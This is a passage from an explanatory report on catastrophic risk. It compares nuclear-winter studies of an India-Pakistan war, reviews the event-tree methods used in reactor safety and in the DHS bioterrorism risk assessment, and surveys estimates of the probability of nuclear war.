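The totals of 5 Tg and 3.7 Tg are close, even though the suburb held far less fuel than an Indian or Pakistani city centre, because the Los Alamos team assumed that all the fuel that burned turned into black carbon. They later said that this overstated the soot in their climate model by a factor of 10 to 100, which would put the real figure between about 0.04 and 0.4 Tg.

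*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020), a study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tested several fuel loads. The team specified fires with a radius of 2 kilometres instead of simulating how they spread, used a weather model to follow the smoke upwards through moist air, and passed the result to a global climate model. With 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, rain soon removed the soot and the global climate did not change. With 16 grams and a hundred simultaneous firestorms, the soot reached the stratosphere and the surface cooled. The dimming lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

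Wagman and colleagues stress that how much the climate cools depends heavily on what the smoke is made of. ZME Science's article on the study says temperatures would drop by 1 to 1.5°C after fires in dense cities, and little or not at all after fires in suburbs.

| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues | Wagman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Assumed firestorms, no fire model | Simulated fire in a US suburb, dry air | Specified fires, simulated plume, moist air |
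| Fuel (g/cm²) | About 13 to 95 in the main target cities | About 1 | 1 to 16 |
| Length of fire | None simulated | 40 minutes | About 4 hours, judging by fuel and heat output |
| Soot | 5 Tg at 9 to 13.5 km | 3.7 Tg, nearly all below 12 km | Low at 1 g/cm², stratospheric at 16 |
| Global cooling | Over 1°C, lasting more than 20 years | Small, detectable for up to 5 years | None at 1 g/cm²; at 16, reportedly 1 to 1.5°C, with dimming for about 4 years |

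Livermore's estimates of the size of the cooling are close to Los Alamos's at one end of the fuel range and to the universities' at the other. Much of the dispute is therefore about the fuel in the cities and how it burns.

### The argument over the fire

Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen published a critical comment on the Los Alamos paper in 2019. The laboratory responded in the same journal with *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), and Hess reviews both the comment and the reply.

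The main complaint was that the simulated suburb held too little fuel for a firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw in air from all sides. Robock and colleagues calculated that it held 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre in the 13 square kilometres around the explosion, and 0.91 over the whole area. The standard US handbook on nuclear weapons effects gives the minimum for a firestorm as about 4, and estimates for wartime Hamburg range from 12 to 47.

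The Los Alamos team replied with two new simulations. Raising the fuel from 1 to 4 grams roughly doubled the soot, and raising it to 72 grams increased the soot only about sixfold, because the fire ran short of oxygen. If these results are right, the simple product overstates how much fuel matters. Six times the original 3.7 Tg is about 22 Tg, but the same correction for unburned carbon reduces this to between 0.2 and 2 Tg, well below the universities' 5 Tg.

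The team also conceded that their fire had not been a firestorm, although the abstract of the 2018 paper had called it one. They argued that a firestorm was unlikely in any case, because Indian and Pakistani cities are mostly concrete, whereas Hiroshima was largely wood. A blast would turn concrete buildings into rubble, and the fuel underneath would smoulder. This is plausible, but furniture, plastics and stored fuel can burn in concrete buildings too, and nobody has surveyed the contents of those buildings well enough to settle the question.

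Los Alamos had the stronger argument about wind. Robock and colleagues thought the simulated wind was too strong for a firestorm, but the Los Alamos reply gave the surface wind as 2.4 metres per second, below the handbook's limit of 3.6.

A stronger objection from the universities was that the Los Alamos simulation used dry air, which left out the heat released when water vapour in a rising plume condenses into cloud. This heat pushes the plume higher, as in a thunderstorm. In 2017 such clouds helped carry smoke from wildfires in British Columbia into the stratosphere. Los Alamos agreed that the question needed more research, but pointed out that the same clouds produce rain, which might remove more than the 20 per cent of soot that Mills had assumed.

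Later work supports the universities on how high the smoke would rise. One kilometre up, a dry plume would have to be about 60°C hotter than the surrounding air to reach the tropical stratosphere, but simulated firestorm plumes are only about 20 to 30°C hotter. In a re-creation of the Los Alamos case, the soot stopped at about 5 kilometres in dry air and reached 12 kilometres at 70 per cent humidity. Livermore's plume dropped from about 15 to 8 kilometres when the team switched off the heat from condensation. Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues (2021) found in *Upper troposphere smoke injection from large areal fires* that moisture affected the amount of high smoke more than anything else they varied. Dry simulations are therefore a poor guide to how high the soot would go. However, the re-creation of the Los Alamos case treated soot as a marker that rain could not wash out, so it does not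 show how much soot would be lost on the way up.

Robock and colleagues also objected that the run was too short, since the fires at Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo burned for hours. According to the Los Alamos team, paper and other light material burn within minutes and produce most of the soot that can reach high altitudes, while heavier items such as furniture smoulder later and their smoke stays low. That would be true of a fire that dies down quickly, but a firestorm keeps drawing in air, so the objection depends on whether a firestorm would form.

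Outsiders have had trouble checking the Los Alamos fire simulation. Scientists who wanted to reproduce its plume had to estimate the fire's heat from a published figure, because the laboratory had neither reported nor archived the exact values. The global climate model is easier to check because anyone can download it, but the two sides already agree on that part of the work.

In a 2019 seminar that Hess describes, Jon Reisner said the laboratory was adding clouds and soot chemistry to its fire model and testing whether modern building materials burn. Recent runs had not produced a firestorm over Los Angeles or Chicago, even with a 100-kiloton bomb. Reisner thought a significant effect on the climate would require attacks on at least 50 to 100 cities in a region.

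### Does it matter who pays?

Ross, a doctoral student in history at Georgetown University, argues that researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly find that nuclear war would disrupt the climate severely, while those at NNSA laboratories play the danger down. Some American strategists want a credible ability to strike first. If smoke from such a strike would ruin the attacker too, that ability is worth less, and so are the weapons programmes that fund Los Alamos.

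Ross also criticises the laboratories because NNSA scientists do not work with their university colleagues on this subject and refer to them as "the nuclear winter community". The evidence about motives is weaker. It includes a 2023 statement to a National Academies committee by Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos, that the subject had implications for national security and that scientists should be even-handed. Ross takes this as a preference for mild estimates, but it could equally be an ordinary call for caution.

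Results divide less neatly by the researchers' employer than Ross suggests. Livermore produced both MacCracken's 1983 estimate of severe cooling and the 1986 study of the Hamburg fire that Mills and colleagues used to justify the soot height they assumed. In 2020, Livermore scientists funded by the NNSA again found that a hundred firestorms would cool the planet. Across the three studies of the South Asian war, fuel load and moisture explain the results better than the researchers' employer does.

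An institution's interests could still affect which inputs its scientists choose and how strongly they word their conclusions. The Los Alamos team simulated a fire in a suburb with little fuel and dry air, both of which favour a mild result, and then called significant cooling highly unlikely. Their simulation also had too much soot, which favours more cooling, but this could not make up for a plume that stayed too low.

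The university group has commitments of its own. Rutgers University's publication list includes a 2016 *New York Times* article by Robock and Toon called "Let's End the Peril of a Nuclear Winter", and Open Philanthropy gave Rutgers about $3 million for this research in 2017. The group also made the severe assumption that all hundred explosions would start large fires. Of the two cities that have suffered nuclear attacks, Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki did not. Ross accepts that criticism of the university studies is often legitimate. The charge of bias is a good reason to ask Los Alamos for its data, but it cannot show which estimate of the fuel in Karachi is right.

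### The National Academies' review

Congress asked for an outside assessment in the defence act for 2021, and the National Academies published the result, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, in June 2025. In the first phase, which required access to classified information, the committee examined how government models estimate the source term, meaning the smoke and other particles that explosions and their fires release. In the second, it reviewed the open research on each step from the use of weapons to the effects on society.

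Radioactive fallout was outside the committee's remit, although earlier studies had treated it as one of the main dangers. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not link any particular war to a particular outcome, so its report gives no estimate of how much the Earth would cool after, for example, a war between India and Pakistan.

The committee proposed four scenarios for others to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The Academies' 1985 study had assumed 25,100. Arsenals have shrunk since then, and the new committee also expected a country to use only about half its stockpile and keep the rest in reserve.

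The National Academies committee considered climate modelling fairly reliable and found much bigger gaps in knowledge about fires, smoke, ecosystems and how people would respond. It also warned that uncertainty builds up along the chain. Suppose an estimate is the product of four factors, each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction. The result is uncertain by a factor of about 9 (3^√4) if the errors are independent, but off by a factor of 81 if all four factors err by that much in the same direction.

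Its main recommendation was a series of model comparison projects, which climate scientists have used for decades. In such projects, several groups run their models with identical inputs, so any differences in the results must come from the models. In the proposed series, one project would establish upper and lower limits for, say, the smoke from a burning city, and the next would use those limits as inputs. If Los Alamos and Livermore simulated the same city block with the same humidity, they could soon show how much of their disagreement comes from their fire models.

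Researchers need surveys and burn tests to find out how much fuel the cities contain and how much soot a burning apartment block gives off. Comparing models would not reveal either, and models that share a mistake will also agree with one another. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by Toon at Stanford in October 2026, notes that nobody has measurements of smoke from burning buildings. Satellites can now map building types and volumes around the world, which would improve the estimates of fuel.

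The National Academies committee wanted NNSA to convene experts to draw up better war scenarios, and to coordinate the mapping of fuel in cities. NNSA has the expertise and the computers, but it also oversees the laboratories that Ross accuses of bias. Because scenarios and fuel are the inputs that affect the results most, university scientists may not trust NNSA's figures unless they help to produce them. More than a year after the review, according to CISAC, no federal agency had set up a research programme.

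### New results and the UN panel

Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal presented simulations in Vienna in May 2026 in which a war between India and Pakistan damaged the ozone layer as much as a larger war between the United States and Russia (Le Page, 2026, *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*). One reason is that smoke from the tropics harms ozone more than smoke from further north.

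*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates deaths from skin cancer caused by ozone loss after a nuclear war. It uses existing simulations with 5 Tg of soot for a South Asian war and 150 Tg for a war between the United States and Russia. Even the smaller war would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. Because a few years of strong ultraviolet light raise a person's risk for life, the deaths would continue for about a century, and the total would be more than five times what it would otherwise be. Like the crop studies, these simulations begin with the soot already high in the atmosphere. If the Los Alamos team is right about the fires, the smaller war would cause far fewer of these deaths.

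The United Nations is preparing its first study of the subject since 1988. The General Assembly set up a panel of 21 scientists in December 2024, and the panel will report to it in 2027. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, lists radioactivity as well as climate, farming, health and the economy among the panel's topics, a wider remit than that of the National Academies committee. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the study, while the United States abstained and Britain, France and Russia voted against it.

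The Japan Times reports that the panel's seven working groups examine existing papers as part of their research. The panel heard from governments and campaigners in New York in April 2026, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). In November, *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), from Pugwash, an international scientists' group that works on disarmament, still listed the panel's assessment as under way.

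The panel may also face questions about its neutrality. One of its deputy chairs, the Nagasaki survivor and doctor Masao Tomonaga, told reporters at the outset that the panel hoped to show that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. None of the three studies of the South Asian war supports a claim that strong. For a war between the United States and Russia, the projected effects again depend on how much smoke would reach the stratosphere.

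## Event trees and the risk of bioterrorism

An event tree is a diagram that splits a disaster into successive steps and gives each branch a probability. Engineers developed the method for disasters that had never happened but whose individual steps had. In the early 1970s, no power reactor meltdown had killed many people, but pumps, valves and generators had failed often enough for people to count the failures.

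Suppose that a reactor loses power from the grid once in ten years. Its backup generators fail to start one time in a hundred, the operators then fail to restore power in time one time in ten, and the containment building leaks in one meltdown in ten. The chance of a large radioactive release by this route is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ per year

Each path through the tree is a scenario, or one row of Kaplan and Garrick's table. The analyst estimates the probability of each step, assuming that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies these to get the probability of the whole path. The analyst estimates the damage at the end of the path separately. Engineers often use a fault tree to get a number such as the one in a hundred for the generators. A fault tree starts from the failure and works back to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it.

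Multiplying the probabilities in an event tree gives the wrong result if the analyst overlooks a cause that can make several systems fail at once. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power, and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators. But analysts can add a branch for floods, and the hazard does not change in response to defences such as a higher sea wall.

### The reactor studies

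The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to convince the public that serious accidents were very unlikely. Until the late 1960s engineers had neither the data nor an accepted method to prove this, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over as regulator. By 1971 NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed fault trees that would also work for reactors.

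Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, proposed adding up the probabilities of a very large number of chains of component failures. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the commission who met him in March 1972, liked the idea but was uneasy. He asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study," according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

Rasmussen and Saul Levine, of the commission's staff, spent three years and $3 million on the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Limited data made their results very uncertain, but the executive summary presented the low accident probabilities with far more confidence than the results justified. Critics attacked the calculations, and the NRC set up an outside review in 1977 and later disavowed the summary. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 restored the study's reputation. The accident began with minor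 faults and a small loss of coolant, which the operators made worse. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error mattered more than the large pipe break that regulators had focused on.

Sandia analysed four of the five power plants in a successor study, the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), and Brookhaven analysed the fifth. As *Evaluation of severe accident risks* explains, the analysts linked four calculations: how often accidents damage the core, how each accident then unfolds, the source term, and the harm to people outside the plant. Reviewers criticised the early results. According to *Revised accident progression and risk analyses for NUREG-1150*, the most important improvement afterwards was in how the laboratories questioned experts about poorly understood processes. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* describes the formal procedure for questioning them as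 one of the project's main contributions.

### The assessment of 2006

In 2004 a presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years, to help the government decide which defences to pay for. The department's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of 2006 was classified and used an event tree. Battelle, the research firm that did much of the work, took the method from the reactor studies. In slides that DHS (2008) later released, Richard Denning of Battelle called the translation from reactor accidents to terrorism "in general straightforward".

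The fullest public description of the tree is in the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008), a chapter of a review that the department had requested. The tree had 17 stages. A group decides how often to attempt attacks, then chooses a type of target and one of 28 agents. Later branches cover how it obtains, prepares and releases the agent, and whether the authorities stop or detect the attack. Separate models estimated the deaths at the end of each path, using figures drawn largely from specialists' opinions. In principle, the tree had about a billion paths. The analysts solved it for one agent at a time, which produced 28 smaller trees. Because many attempts end early, the largest of these had only 192,928 scenarios, and another had 1,184.

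Counts of past attacks could supply hardly any of the branch probabilities, so the department elicited thousands of them from intelligence analysts and other specialists, many of whom worked at Battelle. It asked for a range as well as a best estimate. A Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces uncertain numbers with random draws, then picked one value from each range, solved the whole tree and repeated this 500 times. In each run, the expected deaths from agent *a* were

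R(a) = Σ p(s) × d(s)

where the sum covers every scenario *s* that uses the agent, p(s) is the scenario's probability and d(s) its average death toll. The department reported the mean of the 500 runs for each agent, with the 5th and 95th percentiles to show the spread. It divided all of these by the total for the 28 agents, so that the means added up to 1. The main product was therefore a ranking of agents by their share of the risk.

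The ranking depended heavily on guesses about what attackers would choose. The experts' figures implied about an 80 per cent chance that an attacker would pick one of three agents. Alan Washburn, an operations researcher who examined the work for the review, doubted that the experts knew exactly what they were estimating. In *Review of BTRA Modeling* (2008), he points out that the department asked them for an "input regarding known preferences of terrorists", which people could interpret differently. The analysts then adjusted the answers for each agent's lethality and other properties, which an expert might already have taken into account.

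### The National Research Council's review

The National Research Council of the National Academies advised in 2008 against using the assessment for any decisions until the department had corrected it. Its committee had found mathematical mistakes, needless complexity and a poor model of how terrorists behave.

One of the mistakes is easy to check. The tree allowed for a group that succeeds once and keeps attacking until the authorities stop it. If each further attack succeeds with probability q, the expected number of successful attacks is

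1 + q + q² + q³ + … = 1/(1 − q)

When q is 0.9, this is 10, but the department's formula, 1 + q/(1 + q)², gives 1.25, and Battelle's correction, 1 + q/(1 − q)², gives 91.

In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) accepted that the formula was wrong but said it was the only real mathematical error the committee had found. The formula affected only how often attacks happened, so the department argued that the error dropped out when the analysts divided each agent's risk by the total. This would be right if the error multiplied every agent's risk by the same factor. But the chance of a repeat attack depended on the tree's opening branch, and if groups on different branches favour different agents, some of the error would remain.

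The committee also objected to the division itself, because if new detectors and quarantine rules cut the deaths from every agent to a third, no number in the ranking would change. The ranking also didn't show the government how large the danger was. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) made the same complaint, that the assessment did not show how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with other terrorism or natural disease. The department answered that its customers in the White House had wanted relative risks, and that it could easily produce absolute ones.

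The committee thought the experts' ranges added unnecessary complexity. If an expert thinks the probability of a branch is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, the analyst needs only the average, 0.4, to calculate expected deaths. The department replied that without ranges, officials would have taken the ranking from 1 to 28 as firm. It had the better argument on this point, because the average doesn't show how little the expert knows. Kaplan and Garrick wanted a family of risk curves for the same reason. Even so, the published spreads were too narrow for judging how bad an attack might be. Washburn notes that they covered the experts' uncertainty but left out chance, such as whether an outbreak happens to die out or spread widely.

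The committee criticised the department's epidemic model as too detailed for the available data, but the department said that this model was a proposal for the 2008 assessment. The 2006 version had used that type of model for only the six contagious agents. The department also complained that the committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete" in its interim report and had learned nothing since then that justified changing its mind. Outsiders cannot settle these points because the assessment is classified. According to the department, even the National Academies' own peer reviewers could not read it and had to rely on the committee's description.

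Washburn agreed that the method was not yet rigorous or technically sound, but called the report a "remarkable accomplishment" given the size of the task and the time available.

### Attackers who change their plans

Correcting the formulas would not have accounted for attackers who adapt. The experts assigned fixed probabilities to the attacker's choices, which treated those choices as random. If scientists discovered that an agent was ten times as deadly as they had thought, the calculated deaths would rise, but the estimated probability of an attacker choosing it would stay the same. The committee wanted the analysis to produce that probability instead of taking it from experts.

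Take an invented case with only two agents. An attacker picks agent A with probability 0.6, which would kill 1,000 people on average, or agent B with probability 0.4, which would kill 800. The expected deaths are

0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 800 = 920

The government now buys a perfect defence against A. If the probabilities stay fixed, six attacks in ten fail and expected deaths fall to 0.4 × 800 = 320. If the attacker learns of the defence and switches to B, expected deaths fall only to 800. The defence saves an expected 600 lives in the fixed tree but 120 if the attacker switches, so the fixed tree overstates its value fivefold.

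Real attackers might fall somewhere between the two. Some would not hear about the defence, and others could obtain A but not B. If a fraction w of those who would have used A switch to B, expected deaths are 320 + 480w, and the value of the defence depends mostly on w.

The department denied that it had ignored any of this. It said that the intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their probabilities, and that one member of the committee had agreed in a meeting that they could do so. This is a fair answer for the defences that existed in 2006, but it does not help with defences the government has yet to buy, which are the ones that matter when it decides what to buy.

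Barry Ezell, an army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, of the University of Southern California, answered that objection too, in a note that the department commissioned in May 2008. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows. Experts can base their estimates on current defences and terrorists' present abilities, then revise them whenever a new defence is introduced. In the example, they would raise the probability of B after the government bought the defence against A, and the tree would then give a result close to 800. An event tree can therefore account for an adaptive attacker, as long as the experts make new estimates for every defence under consideration. The department could solve its tree in minutes, but it could not repeat thousands of expert judgements that quickly.

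Ezell and von Winterfeldt also polled seven risk specialists, including John Garrick and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. Five agreed that event trees are useful for assessing terrorism risk. The other two had reservations about relying on probabilistic methods alone, but wanted to supplement event trees with other methods, not drop them. The poll shows that the committee's position was not the consensus of the field. But the questions were about the method in general, and some of the specialists may not have known the 2006 assessment, so the poll is little evidence of whether the department had used the method well. Ezell and von Winterfeldt later expanded their case into a journal article, with the assessment's programme manager, Steven Bennett, among the co-authors.

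### Models in which the attacker chooses

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a later chapter of the review, proposes several replacements. The simplest, a decision tree, looks like an event tree but assigns no probabilities to the attacker's choices. The analyst works backwards from the ends of the paths, averaging over chance events and assuming that the attacker always chooses the option with the most expected deaths.

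Another proposal, by researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, adds the government's choices. The government picks a set of defences *d* that it can afford, the attacker sees them and picks an attack *a*, and the government then limits the damage with a response *m*, such as handing out a vaccine, which it can do only if it has already bought some. The model looks for

min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − reduction(d, a, m)]

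The committee also included a game model in which the harm from each pair of choices is uncertain. The committee recommended red teams, in which people play the terrorists, to find attacks the modellers had missed.

The choice of model can change which defence looks best. Suppose the government could spend the same money on either a perfect defence against agent A or better hospital care that halves the deaths from both agents.

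| Defence | Expected deaths, fixed probabilities | Expected deaths, attacker picks the deadlier option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 920 | 1,000 |
| Perfect against A | 320 | 800 |
| Halves deaths from A and B | 460 | 500 |

If the probabilities are fixed, the government should buy the defence against A, but if the attacker adapts, the government should buy the hospital care. Ranking agents also tends to favour narrow defences. Washburn worried that measures effective against all contagious diseases would look unattractive because most of those diseases ranked low individually.

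But a decision tree requires an assumption about what the attacker wants. The committee assumed that terrorists try to maximize the harm the defender most wants to avoid. It cited a captured al-Qaeda manual as support but acknowledged that other groups might have different priorities. The department thought this assumption overestimated what terrorists know. After a decade of work, its own models could not always predict the consequences of an attack, so a terrorist group could hardly know which choices would kill the most people. The department argued that the harm attackers expect to cause is what matters, and that intelligence agencies know even less about those expectations than about attackers' actions.

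The committee anticipated this objection and argued that its assumption errs on the safe side, because an attacker with any other goal would cause no more deaths than the model predicts. That is true for a given defence, but the model may still not pick the best defence. If the only group planning an attack can make A but not B, the narrow defence would save everyone, while the hospital care that the decision tree recommends would leave 500 people dead.

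In 2006 the department also ran a simpler decision analysis alongside the event tree, scoring the agents on several criteria. The department said this analysis confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the event tree's priorities, and criticised the committee for barely mentioning it. The agreement suggests that much of the ranking did not depend on the details of the tree. It is weaker evidence that the ranking was right, especially if both analyses used the same expert judgements.

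### Stockpiles, plans and the end of an office

The 2006 assessment included a separate list of agents for medical research, based on each agent's share of expected deaths and how well existing treatments worked. But the ranking was only one input to decisions about the national stockpile of drugs and vaccines. Under a 2004 law, the government can use a special fund to buy a treatment only after the department declares the agent a material threat. To make that decision, the department studies a plausible, severe attack with a single agent, and the health department uses the results to model the effects on public health, GAO reported in 2011. The two departments signed a joint plan for these studies in late 2012, according to GAO.

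Elsewhere, officials often made little use of the work. By 2012 the department had spent at least $70 million on more than twenty assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012). The assessments had directly shaped two of the department's twelve plans for responding to such attacks. Officials said the assessments had provided background for seven more plans but could not document this. They had not used the assessments for the other three, and in two of those cases had not known the assessments existed. GAO also looked at seven programmes for detecting or responding to attacks and found that the assessments had directly influenced one, BioWatch, a network of air samplers in large cities. The department had used the assessments to confirm that BioWatch could generally detect the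 highest-ranked agents.

GAO asked for written rules on when officials should consult the assessments. The department agreed, but in 2016 it put the rules on hold indefinitely while it developed a new tool. The department had identified 102 of its programmes that could affect the risk of such attacks and was trying to estimate how much each could reduce it. This approach was closer to what the reviewers had wanted in 2008, since it compared defences instead of agents. The work was at an early stage when GAO closed its recommendation as not implemented.

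The assessments later moved to the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. Its head, Mary Ellen Callahan, told Congress in March 2024 that a summary of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was the office's "capstone document". In *Securing our Nation from WMDs*, Callahan (2024) said the office used it to look for gaps in the country's defences and to help federal, state and local agencies set priorities. The office was already losing staff because Congress had not renewed its legal authority for the long term. After leaving the office, Callahan warned in *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, published in The Hill, that the government might shut it down.

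By May 2026 it had done so. Coyle (2026) reports in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, a post on a chemical security blog, that the department's spending law for the 2026 fiscal year split up the office's staff, money and duties. Training went to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and a civil servant, rather than an assistant secretary, now coordinates what remains. Coyle thinks some of the transfers make sense but expects the work to have much less influence in the department. The post does not mention who took over the risk assessments.

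## Estimates of the probability of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism

Researchers have estimated the chance of nuclear war from the historical record, the steps that could lead to war, and expert opinion. Their estimates of the yearly chance range from less than one in a thousand to about one in six, though the researchers do not all define nuclear war the same way.

### What the record can rule out

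The 3/N limit of about 3.7 per cent a year still leaves a wide range of possible risks. The chance of 81 years without nuclear use in war is 44 per cent if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and 92 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. A tenfold reduction in the yearly risk therefore only about doubles the chance of such a record.

Over a long period the difference is large. If the yearly chance is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one war in a century is

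1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If the risk of nuclear war is 0.1 per cent a year, the risk over a century is about 10 per cent. Martin Hellman, the Stanford cryptographer whose article led to the National Academies study, discusses these calculations in a course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012). He compares a 1 per cent yearly risk to living in a town surrounded by ten thousand modern nuclear power plants.

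The risk of nuclear war has not been constant. In a later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman guesses that the month of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles on the island, accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. He still uses a constant rate for the future because nobody knows when the next such month will come.

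### Multiplying the steps to war

Hellman's 2008 paper, *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*, was apparently the first quantitative analysis of that risk. Like the reactor studies, it breaks the disaster into steps, and it covers only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba.

Between 1960 and 2010 Hellman counted three events that could have started such a crisis: the American missiles in Turkey that led to the crisis of 1962, a threat by Ronald Reagan in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. Three events in fifty years is 6 per cent a year. One of the three led to a crisis, so the next factor is a third. For the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use, Hellman had nothing to count and turned to the people who had been there. John F. Kennedy had put the odds of war at between one in three and even, while the president's national security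 adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought they were about 1 per cent. Hellman used 10 to 50 per cent:

0.06 × ⅓ × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.002 to 0.01 per year

The probability of nuclear use is the chance that somebody uses at least one nuclear weapon. For full-scale nuclear war, Hellman compared the danger to that from 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, equivalent to a probability of 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year.

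Very little evidence supports any of these factors. One crisis from three events is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true proportion anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. Hellman discounted Bundy's estimate because Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and gave little thought to Soviet troops' battlefield nuclear weapons on the island. That is a good reason to think Bundy was too optimistic, but it does not make 10 per cent the lowest reasonable figure. With Bundy's 1 per cent, the bottom of the range for nuclear use would fall from 0.2 to 0.02 per cent a year. Hellman calls the result a lower bound because it ignores every crisis that does not involve Cuba, but it is a lower bound only if the figures for Cuba are not too high.

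After Russia invaded Ukraine, Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the risk before the invasion to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With one bullet in six chambers, these are annual risks of about 1.1 per cent and 17 per cent. The war's first four years passed without nuclear use, but even if the annual risk were 17 per cent, the chance of four years without nuclear use would be nearly half.

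### War by mistake

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, looked at a different route, in which the United States or Russia wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it thinks is a counterattack. In simplified form, their fault trees give

yearly risk = false alarms per year × chance that an alarm passes the checks × chance that leaders then launch

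Suppose there is one serious false alarm a year, the officers on duty believe one in a hundred of these alarms, and leaders launch in response to one in ten of those. The risk is then 0.1 per cent a year. Leaders are probably much more willing to launch in a crisis, when they already expect an attack, so the estimate also depends on how often crises happen and how long they last. Barrett and colleagues had little data on this, because the Cuban crisis is the main case of American strategic forces going on high alert.

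Two of the same researchers helped to extend the approach to all routes to nuclear war. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) set out 14 scenarios on two main branches, one in which a state intends to strike first and one in which it believes it is retaliating. They declined to calculate a probability, which they said would take considerable guesswork. The model can still help in choosing an alert level for missiles. High alert may deter an attack but makes a launch on a false alarm more likely, so the best level depends on which branch is more probable.

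### What near misses prove

Baum and colleagues also listed 60 incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war, including the one that did, the Second World War. Hellman argues that such incidents contain information that a count of actual nuclear wars leaves out, and gives the example of Concorde. The airliner had no fatal crashes until July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and the leaking fuel caught fire. Before then, its tyres had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank.

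Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, did the best-known research on nuclear near misses. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he searched American military records and found many accidents and false alarms that safety rules had failed to prevent. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, on the fence. The alarm set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, where pilots of nuclear-armed fighters headed for the runway, believing that war had begun. Sagan argued that extra safeguards can cause accidents by making a system more complicated and the people in it less careful. Kenneth Waltz, who debated Sagan in print, held that fear of retaliation keeps the chance of war near zero.

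None of these incidents ended in war, so they can also serve as evidence that the safeguards work. Baum and colleagues cite a 2014 review by Patricia Lewis and others, who argued that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, and a 2017 article by Bruno Tertrais, who argued that none since 1945 had. The facts of some incidents are also in doubt. In one account of the Cuban crisis, a Soviet submarine captain under attack by American ships ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In others, Arkhipov only helped to calm the captain, and the submarine never came close to firing. If the first account is right, Hellman thinks 25 per cent is a reasonable figure for the chance of a launch because one of the two officers wanted to fire, though two officers are a very small sample.

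Counting incidents does not settle the matter. Leaving out the Second World War, the list has 59 incidents over 73 years, none of which led to nuclear war. The 3/N rule then limits the chance of war to 3/59 per incident, or about 5 per cent. The limit for a year is

(59/73) × (3/59) = 3/73 ≈ 4 per cent

The number of incidents cancels out, so the limit is the same as the one calculated from the 73 years alone. A list of near misses therefore adds information only if historians can judge how close each one came, which is what Lewis and Tertrais disagree about. Concorde's engineers could have learned from other aircraft how often a fuel leak starts a fire, but nobody has comparable data on leaders who think that missiles are on their way.

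### Estimates by individuals

*On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras, 2021), the Applied Physics Laboratory volume that contains Hellman's chapter, collects estimates by politicians and analysts. The last column of the table converts them to the chance over ten years where possible.

| Who | Estimate | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear war** | | |
| John F. Kennedy, 1962 | One in three to even that the Cuban crisis would lead to war | Applies to one crisis |
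| McGeorge Bundy, 1988 | Up to 1 in 100 that it would lead to nuclear war | Applies to one crisis |
| Martin Hellman, 2008 | 0.2 to 1 per cent a year, from a crisis like Cuba | 2 to 10 per cent |
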